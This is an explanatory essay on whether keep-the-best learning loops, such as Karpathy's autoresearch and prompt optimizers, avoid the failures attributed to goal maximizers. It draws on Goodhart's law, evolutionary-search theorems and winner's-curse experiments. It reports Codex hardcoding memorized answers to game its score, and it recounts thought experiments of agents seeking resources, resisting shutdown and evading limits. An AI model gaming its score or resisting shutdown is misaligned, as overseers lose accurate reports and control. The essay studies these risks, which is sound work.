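# Keeping the best behavior found so far as an alternative to maximizing goals

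## Maximizers and the keep-the-best rule

A keep-the-best system is a learning system that keeps the best behavior it has found so far, tries variants of it, and rejects the variants that score worse. It never has to work out which possible behavior is best. Much of AI safety theory concerns agents that do work this out, or come close, and many of the field's warnings are based on what such agents would do. It is less settled how many of those warnings apply to systems that only improve on their current behavior.

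A well-known recent example is autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, in which an AI coding agent edits the training code of a small language model without supervision. According to the README of Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), the agent changes the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved, reverts to the previous version if not, and then repeats the process. The score is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The agent can change anything in the training file, including the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size, but it may not edit the file with the evaluation code. At twelve runs an hour, a user with a single GPU can expect about a hundred experiments overnight.

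Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%, as Kahn reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026). Kahn describes these as gains in training time. According to a Techstrong.ai article, *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle*, they lowered the validation loss of a 12-layer model, which fits the rules of the loop better. Karpathy then applied the same 20 changes to a 24-layer model. They cut the time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, according to the *Leaderboard* page of nanochat, Karpathy's open project for training small language models. The page also says the run used a private version of autoresearch, so its settings may have differed from the published ones.

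### Four failures of maximizers

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Karpathy's loop improves a program instead of a policy, but the same analysis covers both. The *true objective* is what the designers want to achieve, in this case a better way of training language models. The *proxy* is the measurable score that stands in for it. The two differ here because the five-minute limit favors changes that help quickly, regardless of their effect in a longer run. The successful transfer to a model twice as deep is decent evidence that the proxy was fair, at least for that increase in depth. A *maximizer* is an agent that picks whichever available option has the highest expected score. Karpathy's loop is not a maximizer, because it compares each candidate only with the current version of the script.

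Alignment researchers attribute four main failures to maximizers. The most familiar is exploiting errors in the proxy, and there is a clear recent example, although it comes from a keep-the-best loop. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write programs to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech-recognition transcript and split the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Over three runs each, Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007, but Codex achieved its score largely by memorizing answers. Its three final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

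The researchers then changed four things at once: they added a held-out test set, stopped showing the expected answers in failure reports, told both agents about the split in the data, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization and the gap in scores both disappeared, but it is impossible to say which change was responsible. The acceptance rule alone did not determine the first round's results, since all six runs used the same one. The agents differed in what they proposed and when they stopped. Three runs per agent are too few to conclude much about the two products in general.

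Maximizers also tend toward extreme options that nobody has tested. The Alignment Forum article *edge instantiation* recounts how Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The designers didn't specify how large a smile should be, and the plan with the most smiles makes each one as small as possible. Stuart Russell observed more generally that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Forbidding one bad extreme may only move the maximum to another. In the article's main example, an agent that has to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to do the moving. These are thought experiments, and the article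 presents its thesis as a hypothesis about advanced systems.

A third complaint is that a maximizer keeps using more resources even when its goal is capped. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, uses the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. Giving it one point if at least one car is pink, and nothing extra for a second car, does not solve the problem, because the agent can never be entirely certain that it has succeeded. It prefers a plan with a 99.99% chance of producing a pink car to one with a 99.9% chance, and painting more cars is one way to raise the chance. As long as a little more energy always raises the probability a little, the agent has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

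The remaining failure is seeking resources and resisting shutdown. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. An agent that maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full has reason to make copies of itself in case one breaks down, and to guard against anything that might remove the water. It also has reason to stop a person from switching it off, even if no one gave it a wish to survive, because shutdown might leave the cauldron empty. The argument assumes an agent that understands its surroundings and plans ahead, which a training script does not do.

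### Goodhart's law

Much of this falls under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a simple model. A regulator cares about a goal G but can only see a proxy M, and therefore admits only those states of the world where M is at least some threshold c. They distinguish four ways in which the link between M and G can fail:

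- *Regressional*: M equals G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance, a state that scores m has an expected goal value of only m/2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
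- *Causal*: the act of raising the proxy breaks its connection to the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case. If informative answers happen to be long, a learned score may reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, works on the proxy. The standard story, possibly untrue, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

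Codex's hardcoding of verse numbers resembles the cobra example. The researchers gave the agent a score to improve, and it did so in a way they had not intended.

How much damage to expect depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a model in which the proxy M is the goal G plus an error term. If the errors are normally distributed, the law holds only in a very weak form. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, then among the states with the highest values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

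None of this requires a maximizer. In a keep-the-best system, the score of the current best version serves as the threshold c, and every accepted change raises it. The effect of Goodhart's law depends on how far the threshold rises and what kinds of candidates the search can reach along the way. Given time, a system that raises its score in small steps can put as much pressure on a flawed proxy as one that goes directly to the maximum.

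### The parts of a keep-the-best system

The basic loop is five lines long. The *incumbent* is the best version found so far. "Beats" means a lower score in Karpathy's case and a higher score elsewhere.

```
incumbent = starting version; best = score(incumbent)
repeat until the stopping rule applies:
    candidate = propose(incumbent, history), within the step limit
    s = score(candidate)
    if s beats best: incumbent = candidate; best = s
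```

The rule guarantees only that the incumbent's recorded score never gets worse. Everything else depends on the proposer, the score, the acceptance rule, the step limit and the stopping rule, which designers can vary separately. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing code, and a third loop that let an agent improve that tool. The measure was how many problems from SWE-bench, a standard collection of software problems, an agent could solve with the tool's help.

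| Part | Karpathy | Askarbekuly and colleagues | *TDAD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A coding agent | Claude Code or Codex | Claude Code |
| Score | Validation bits per byte after five minutes | Sum of three kinds of error | Results on 5 to 25 SWE-bench problems |
| Acceptance rule | Keep if better | Keep if better; prefer the simpler of two equal solutions | Unit tests must pass; keep if better or level |
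| Step limit | Any change to one file | One idea per experiment | One focused change |
| Stopping rule | Set in the instruction file | 30 experiments, one hour, or about 15 failures to improve | Ran for 15 rounds |

These loops differ most from older practice in their proposer. Critics quoted by Kahn said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have used for years. AutoML systems also run experiments in a loop, but they tend to choose changes by random variation or with evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy's agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write any code, and Karpathy dismissed the older methods as far weaker. A proposer that can write any code will find improvements that random tuning would miss, but it also carries a safety risk because it can write a table of memorized answers, which random changes to a few settings would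 hardly ever produce.

Acceptance rules don't always keep only the best-scoring version. The *TDAD* loop also kept changes that left the share of problems solved unchanged, so that the search could explore, and restored the best version after five rejections in a row. It accepted 4 of 15 changes, and the share of problems solved rose from 12% to 60%. However, on a test of 5 to 25 problems, one lucky solution moves the score by 4 to 20 percentage points. When scores are this noisy, the best-scoring of several candidates tends to be overrated, an effect called the winner's curse. People can also decide which changes to accept. According to nanochat, an entry that beats the record may still be rejected if it bloats the code or seems too esoteric, and a change must also work for models of other depths.

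Karpathy's published version has almost no limit on step size. The agent may edit only one file, but that file contains the entire model and its training procedure, and the agent can rewrite all of it in a single experiment. A designer who wants small steps therefore has to require them separately from the keep-the-best rule.

### Does the search maximize, or does its product?

People who ask whether such a system is a maximizer often confuse two questions. The first is whether the search picks the best option available. The second is whether the policy that the search keeps picks the highest-scoring of its own options when it runs.

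A search and the program it returns can differ in whether they maximize. A search that tries every possible lookup table of a certain size and returns the best one maximizes, but the table it returns doesn't weigh any options. In the Quran experiment, the search didn't maximize, because it only compared each candidate with the best one so far. Yet both agents arrived at a program that maximizes in one step, where it matches the transcript to the text by dynamic programming, a technique that finds the highest-scoring alignment exactly. That step is harmless, because its only options are ways of lining up a transcript with some verses.

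For the search, the answer is also a matter of degree. If there are finitely many options, the scores are exact, and the proposer always has some chance of reaching any option from the current one, a keep-the-best search will eventually find a maximum, though it takes longer. If the proposer makes only small changes, the search may get stuck well below the maximum.

Individual stages can maximize as well. *Edge instantiation* describes an agent that accepts any plan above a certain standard and still floods the room, because one of the routines that suggest plans was trying to minimize its own use of disk space and happened to favor the flood. Some recent loops have a maximizing stage by design. *Rehearse* (2026) adds to autoresearch a judge that ranks the proposed changes before any training, and in its live experiments only the top-ranked change got a full run. With a short list of proposals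 this is a mild form of maximizing, but the loop now selects for the judge's opinion as well as the measured score.

Arbital's alignment article *Other-izing* uses the term "meliorizer" for an agent that applies the keep-the-best rule to its own conduct, replacing its current policy only with one of higher expected utility. The article's objection is that becoming a maximizer might itself have higher expected utility. The rule would then approve the change, because it compares policies only by their expected utility and can't exclude those that are maximizers.

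### Remove, delay or hide

We can classify each part of a keep-the-best system by whether it removes, delays or hides each of the four failures. A part removes a failure if the failure cannot occur however long the search runs and however capable the proposer becomes. It delays a failure if a longer search or a better proposer brings the failure back. It hides a failure if the failure occurs but the scores look at least as good as they would without it.

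The same loop can show more than one of these. Askarbekuly and colleagues made the scoring program read-only, which removes the exploit of rewriting the scorer as long as the protection holds, but this did nothing about memorized answers. A weak proposer is a typical source of delay. In *edge instantiation*, an agent with few options may show only normal-looking solutions until a wider search reaches the extreme ones. The first Quran study is an example of hiding, because its scores put Codex ahead by a factor of ten and only inspecting the programs revealed how much of that lead came from memorized answers.

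## Elitist selection in evolutionary search

Most theorems about the keep-the-best rule come from evolutionary computation, a field that dates back to the 1960s. An evolutionary algorithm holds one or more candidate solutions, makes randomly changed copies of them, and uses a score to decide which survive. It is *elitist* if the best solution found so far always survives. The theory mostly assumes that scores are exact, so it ignores the luck involved in noisy tests. This assumption helps researchers prove under what conditions an elitist search reaches the maximum and how long that takes.

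### The (1+1) algorithm

The simplest elitist search is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, in which one parent produces one offspring per round. It looks for the highest-scoring string of n bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Wegener, in *On the design and analysis of evolutionary algorithms*, sets it out in these steps:

1. Choose a string at random.
2. Make a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/n, independently of the others.
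3. Replace the string with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.
4. Go back to step 2.

One bit flips on average. The chance that exactly k bits flip is about 1/(e·k!), where e is about 2.718, which gives 37% for one bit and 0.3% for five. Large changes are therefore rare, but any change is possible.

Step 3 accepts ties, as the *TDAD* loop did. This lets the search move more freely, which can help or hurt a great deal. In one of Wegener's examples, all strings of ones followed by zeros have the same score, except that the all-ones string scores twice as much. A search that accepts ties drifts along these strings and reaches the all-ones string in at most on the order of n^3 steps. A search that accepts only strict improvements stays at the first of these strings it finds, usually near the all-zeros end, and has to flip almost every bit at once, which takes exponentially long. But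 Wegener also describes a landscape where drifting leads into traps, and accepting only strict improvements works far better there.

### Plus and comma selection

Larger versions have μ parents and λ offspring. In *plus* selection, written (μ+λ), parents compete with their offspring and the best μ from both groups survive. In *comma* selection, written (μ,λ), the algorithm discards the parents and keeps the best μ offspring, even if all of them are worse. Suppose a parent scores 60 and its three offspring score 57, 58 and 59. Plus selection keeps the parent, while comma selection keeps the offspring that scored 59.

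Unlike plus selection, comma selection is not elitist. Many practitioners accept the usual argument for comma selection, that a search sometimes has to get worse before it can get better. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes a software framework for CMA-ES, a widely used method for optimizing real-valued parameters. The framework uses comma selection by default and offers elitism as an option, which improves local convergence but reduces exploration. Both kinds of selection also work when a language model writes the offspring, as in *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026).

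### What keeping the best guarantees

The canonical genetic algorithm, an early design without elitism, recombines and mutates a population of strings, then picks survivors at random with probability proportional to their scores. Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) that, whatever the scoring function, it never converges to the global optimum, meaning that the probability of having an optimal string in the population does not tend to 1. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the algorithm finds the optimum and loses it again infinitely often. Rudolph also proved that the algorithm does converge if it stores the best string found so far.

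Those theorems cover a stored copy that takes no part in producing new strings. In elitist selection, the best solution also serves as a parent, so it affects where the search goes next. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* (1996) extends the result to this case. In outline, the proof assumes that every step has a probability of at least p > 0 of hitting the optimum, wherever the search currently is. The chance of missing it t times in a row is then at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Elitism ensures that the search never loses the optimum after hitting it. With p = 0.001, the chance that the search still lacks the optimum after 5,000 steps is below 1%.

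Given enough time and a proposer that can reach every behavior, keeping the best one found so far is a way of maximizing. Using this rule therefore does not by itself protect a system from the failures of maximizers.

However, "enough time" can be impractically long. The (1+1) algorithm on 100 bits has a guaranteed p of only 10^−200, because in the worst case all 100 bits have to flip at once. Trying every string takes only 2^100 evaluations, or about 10^30. Such worst cases do exist. In *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) point to functions on which the algorithm needs on the order of n^n steps. Rudolph argued in 1994 that convergence alone is of no practical interest, because anyone can list all the solutions of a finite problem in finite time.

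A search that uses comma selection still has the guarantee if its designers save the best result. Rudolph, in *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies*, notes that a non-elitist search with such a record is in effect elitist. The solution that people end up using is what matters for safety. A team that lets its search move to worse programs but deploys the highest-scoring one it ever found is running a keep-the-best system.

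Some comma strategies converge even without a record. Rudolph's example searches for the lowest point of a smooth bowl in three dimensions, using a step length proportional to the distance from the bottom. With two offspring per round, the squared distance falls by a ninth per round on average. Setting the step length this way requires knowing the slope of the bowl, which a practical search would have to estimate.

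### How fast an elitist search can maximize

The standard test of speed is OneMax, a function whose score is the number of ones in a string. The (1+1) algorithm needs on the order of e·n·ln n evaluations to reach the string of all ones, or about 1,250 for 100 bits. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives a more exact formula with the same first term, which comes to about 1,070. Random sampling would need about 10^30 evaluations on average.

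The difference arises because every correct bit raises the score, so the algorithm keeps it. If k zeros remain, the chance of flipping exactly one of them and nothing else is at least k/(e·n). With 50 zeros left out of 100 bits, nearly one step in five succeeds. Progress slows toward the end, and the last zero takes about 270 steps. Adding up the waiting times for each zero gives the n·ln n growth.

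According to *Theoretical Analyses of Evolutionary Algorithms on Time-Linkage OneMax with General Weights* (2023), OneMax is the easiest of all functions with a single optimum for the (1+1) algorithm. The algorithm is similarly fast on some other functions. Wegener reports that it takes on the order of n·ln n steps on every function that adds up fixed weights for the individual bits, even if the first bit is worth more than all the others combined.

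Hwang and Witt point out that their results hold for any hidden string, not just the string of all ones, provided that the score counts the matching bits. A search can thus find an arbitrary 100-bit password in about a thousand guesses if each guess reveals how many bits are right. Similarly, if part of an exploit raises the score and each further piece raises it a little more, an elitist search can assemble the whole exploit quickly without any plan to do so.

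### Local optima

A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although better solutions exist elsewhere. The usual model is the Jump function, where a string's score rises with its number of ones, drops sharply when only a few zeros remain, and reaches its maximum at all ones. With 100 bits and a jump of three, strings with 97 ones score 100, strings with 98 or 99 ones score 2 or 1, and the string of all ones scores 103. An elitist search quickly reaches 97 ones, but then has to flip the three remaining zeros in a single step without changing any other bit.

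The formula in Doerr (2021), *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, gives an expected wait of about 2.7 million evaluations, and about 26 billion for a jump of five.

Doerr proved that comma selection does not help on Jump, even though it can step down into the valley. For all reasonable settings, it takes at least as long as plus selection, apart from minor terms. An offspring is an exact copy of its parent with probability about 1/e, so if each parent has fewer than about 2.7 offspring, good solutions die out faster than they multiply, and the search takes exponentially long on any function with few optima. With more offspring per parent, and enough of them overall, a copy of the best parent almost always survives, so comma selection behaves much like plus selection. If the search does enter the valley, the slope usually leads it back to where it came from.

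Doerr describes two functions on which comma selection outperforms plus selection, and does not advise against it in general. In Cliff, the score drops once and then rises to the optimum, so a search that accepts the drop can keep climbing. Comma selection needs at most on the order of n^25 evaluations there, while plus selection almost always needs at least n^(n/4). The gap is enormous for long strings, but the two expressions are equal at 100 bits. The other function is a trap whose score leads away from the optimum. A (1,1) algorithm, which has one parent and one offspring and always accepts the offspring, beats elitist search on it because it ignores the score, though it still needs more evaluations than trying every string.

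Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) found a more realistic case in favor of comma selection in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*. They start from OneMax and give a small, randomly chosen fraction of strings a bonus. The bonuses are fixed, so testing a string twice gives the same result. Earlier research had shown that if all bonuses are equal, plus selection is slower by a factor of at most about n·log n. When the bonuses instead vary in size, following a normal or exponential distribution, the number of evaluations plus selection needs grows faster than any power of n, while comma selection still needs only on the order of n·log n.

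Plus selection fails here because it gets stuck on a string with a bonus and usually finds a string with a slightly larger bonus before it finds one with more ones. The new string is harder to leave and typically has fewer ones. As this repeats, the search moves away from the target, even if it had come close. This fits the description of Goodhart's law well, although Lengler and colleagues do not present it that way. If the number of ones is the true objective, the score is a proxy and the bonuses are its errors. Plus selection keeps the largest errors, whereas comma selection soon loses them.

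Elitism can also slow the search on problems it does solve. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, study DeceivingLeadingBlocks, a problem in which the score misleads the search at one small block of bits after another. They prove that an elitist search with one parent and one offspring that treats all bits alike needs at least on the order of n^3 evaluations. The Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes accepts a worse solution, needs about n^2.

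### When the score depends on the past

In many real problems, the score of a solution depends on what came before it. The time-linkage version of OneMax is a simple model of this. The score is the number of ones in the current string, minus n if the previous string began with a 1. The highest score goes to a string of all ones that follows a string beginning with 0.

An elitist search can get permanently stuck by accepting one good candidate. Suppose a five-bit string scores one point for each 1 it contains, but loses five points if it follows a string that begins with 1. If the incumbent is 10110 and it replaced a string beginning with 0, its score is 3. Every new candidate follows 10110 and so loses five points. Even 11111 would score 0, so the algorithm rejects every candidate from then on. The search also gets stuck if it reaches 11111 right after a string beginning with 1, because 11111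 then scores 0 and all other candidates score below 0.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems* that the (1+λ) algorithm ends in one of these traps with a probability that tends to 1 as the strings get longer. Their bound only becomes informative for strings of more than 100,000 bits, but the elitist algorithm also failed to reach the optimum in their experiments. Comma selection reaches it with probability 1 because it ignores the parent's score. However, it needs the right number of offspring, about ten at 100 bits, and the proven limit on the expected time is then on the order of n^4·log n. With far fewer offspring the search cannot climb, and with far more it hardly ever leaves the all-ones trap.

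Elitism causes only part of the problem. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on Fitness Function with Time-linkage Property* (2020) shows that an elitist algorithm usually succeeds if it has enough parents, at least about 37 for each bit in the string, because a single trapped string then cannot take over the population. The way the algorithm compares scores also contributes, since the incumbent keeps a score it received under conditions that no candidate can have again. If the algorithm rescored 10110 as its own successor, the score would be −2 and the search could move on, although rescoring would not free it from 11111.

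### Getting stuck is not a safeguard

The keep-the-best rule sets no limit on how high the score may go. A search may get stuck at a local optimum before it reaches the extreme solutions that make maximizers dangerous, but at best this delays the failure. How long the delay lasts depends on the proposer, the landscape and the budget.

Running the search several times can be enough to find the maximum. In another of Wegener's examples, the score is found by subtracting roughly half the string's length from the number of ones and squaring the result. For 100 bits, the score peaks at about 2,467 for all zeros and about 2,533 for all ones. A run that climbs the lower peak can escape only by flipping all 100 bits at once, so the expected time to find the maximum is on the order of n^n for a string of n bits. Yet nearly half of all runs climb the higher peak and finish in about n·log n steps, so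 ten independent runs will all miss the maximum only about once in a thousand attempts.

Changing the proposer can also shorten the wait. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) found in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that flipping more bits per step makes the (1+1) algorithm much faster on Jump. With 100 bits and a jump of five, raising the average from one flipped bit to five cuts the expected wait for the final step from 26 billion evaluations to about 420 million. Recombination can shorten it further, since two parents that each have three zeros, all in different places, produce the string of all ones with a probability of 1 in 64. Wegener reports that, for any fixed jump size, an algorithm with occasional recombination solves Jump in at most the order of n^2·log n steps, while mutation alone at the standard rate needs at least n^k for a jump of k. Such gaps would be a weak barrier to a coding agent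 like Karpathy's, which can rewrite a whole file in one experiment.

Designers also have good reason to make such changes, because a stalled search looks like poor performance. They would then remove the restraint without having decided to rely on it in the first place.

There is no reason to expect the solution where a search gets stuck to be harmless. In the experiment with random bonuses, plus selection settles on strings with badly inflated scores, often far from the target. A search with a flawed proxy can get stuck on an exploit as easily as on a genuine solution, and the keep-the-best rule will then reject every genuine candidate that scores lower than the exploit.

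## Noisy scores and tests for accepting a change

The theorems about elitist search assume exact scores, but most real loops have to estimate each candidate's score from a limited set of test items. These estimates may be too high or too low, so a worse candidate can replace the incumbent even though the recorded score never falls.

### The winner's curse

Suppose that K candidates are equally good, with a true score of m, and that each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. Candidate k then has a measured score of m + e·Z_k, where Z_k is a standard normal variable. The search picks the highest score, which on average is

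m + e·κ_K, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables.

The winner's true score is still m, so it looks better than it is by e·κ_K. The factor κ_K is 0 for a single candidate, 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. It grows slowly after that, reaching only about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates.

If a program gets 80% of all possible items right, its score on a test of 100 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best of 16 such programs will score about 87%, which is 7 points above its true accuracy. With 400 items, the standard error halves and the best program scores about 83.5%.

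In 2006, Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even when the test is unbiased. Each of the 16 scores is right on average, and the winner's score is too high only because it was chosen for being the highest.

Choosing the candidate with the highest measured score can still be the right decision, even though that score tends to be too high. If the candidates' true scores have standard deviation s and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score on average by κ_K · e²/√(s² + e²), where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. This overestimate is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. With s and e both at 4 points, the best of 16 candidates measures about 10 points above the average candidate, and about 5 of those points are real.

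A keep-the-best loop adds a further bias because it records only the changes that seem to help. A candidate that is worse than the incumbent by one standard error, here 4 points, still has a 16% chance of measuring better. In those cases the measurement error averages 1.53 standard errors, so the loop records an average gain of about 2 points for a change that actually loses 4.

### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

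In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much this matters when a language model improves its own instructions. Their loop starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a selection set of n items and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Every round uses the same n items, as is common in such systems.

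The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also kept 600 items per task out of the loop to get a held-out score.

In exploratory runs, they scored every candidate on the held-out items to see what the loop was choosing from. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers changed these figures little. With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the measured lead of the best of four rewrites over the average rewrite was real.

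For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and tests in writing before the first run. They compared four combinations of model and task, with nine versions of the loop and eight runs of each. They also took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring and not what the proposer could learn. Greedy acceptance gave these results, in percentage points:

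| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Selection minus held-out score, 16 items | Selection minus held-out score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (p = 0.058). A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but there was no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

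Banking77 is the clearest case of a hidden failure. With a selection set of 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points, so anyone reading the log would have seen steady progress. Held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The *TDAD* loop used selection sets of about this size.

A newer model did not solve the problem. Hu and Tang ran the loop eight times with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the reported gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points, again within the margin of error. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6. All these experiments used short instructions and fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to coding agents.

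To correct the misleading reports, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took only 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as the average gain in those runs, and distinguishing instructions that differ by a few points would take a few hundred items.

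### The same problem in prompt optimizers

GEPA is a widely used prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of programs instead of a single incumbent. It uses a language model to rewrite a program's instruction based on failures on training items. At the end, it returns the program that scored best on a validation set that it reuses throughout. Hu and Tang ran GEPA five times per setting and checked the returned programs on their 600 held-out items.

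With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, validation scores on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On Banking77 they rose by 18.8 points for a real gain of 1.2, and on GSM8K they rose by 6.2 points although the program was 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, the validation gains and real gains differed by at most 3 points. When GEPA started from a strong program and had 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These figures do not cast doubt on the results in the original GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

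The larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't make its programs detectably better. At an equal budget, a smaller set leaves more evaluations for search. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 programs with 16 validation items and only 9 with 256. MIPROv2, another optimizer, chooses from a fixed list of proposed instructions, so it can't use the extra evaluations to search more widely. Its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with the larger set.

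### Lucky incumbents

Once a loop accepts a candidate whose score is too high by luck, that error affects every later comparison. The error in a measured gain is the new candidate's error minus the incumbent's, so an incumbent with an inflated score is hard to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

Suppose the incumbent has a true score of 80 but a recorded score of 87, and each new candidate's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A candidate with a true score of 84 will score above 87 only 23% of the time, so the loop will usually reject a real improvement. A candidate with a true score of 76 will be accepted only 0.3% of the time. The inflated score unintentionally makes the acceptance test stricter. If the loop instead remeasured the incumbent each round, it would accept the better candidate 76% of the time and the worse one 24% of the time.

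In the pre-registered greedy runs with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 13.6 points in the second half of the run. In the exploratory runs where Hu and Tang could check every candidate, the share that measured better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that really was better fell only to 16%. But most of these late improvements were under 1.8 points, which is within the error of the held-out score, so it is unclear whether lock-in makes the loop's results much worse.

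Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new selection set in every round, in three exploratory runs on TREC with 64 items. The loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused the same set, and a larger share of them were harmful. Its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs in a single setting are weak evidence, but they suggest that fresh data can make a greedy loop worse when most proposals are harmful.

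### Betting on a candidate

Most of the stricter acceptance rules start from a paired comparison. The incumbent and the candidate are tested on the same items, and the rule counts only the items that exactly one of them gets right. Sharing the items removes the chance that one program drew easier items than the other. If two programs are each right 80% of the time and disagree on 10% of the items, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 3 points on 100 shared items, compared with nearly 6 points on two separate sets of 100.

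ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, turns the paired comparison into a series of bets on the candidate:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Have both versions answer the next item. Skip the item if both are right or both are wrong.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Reject it if the items run out first.

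The factors 1.5 and 0.5 correspond to betting half the wealth each time. With α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins. If it loses once, it needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair at best, and the average wealth can never exceed 1. If the wealth reached 20 with a probability above 1/20, a player who stopped there would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible. The chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is therefore at most α. This bound is an application of Ville's inequality, and it holds no matter how often the loop checks the wealth. An ordinary test needs a sample size fixed in advance, because checking it repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would produce too many false alarms.

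ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, again with loops that edit instructions. The selection set had 40 items, and ZayxShawn checked each decision on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, so there was one large improvement to find. On school math, greedy acceptance made 3 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results on the 120 checking items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion model, both rules ended with the same gain of 57 points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

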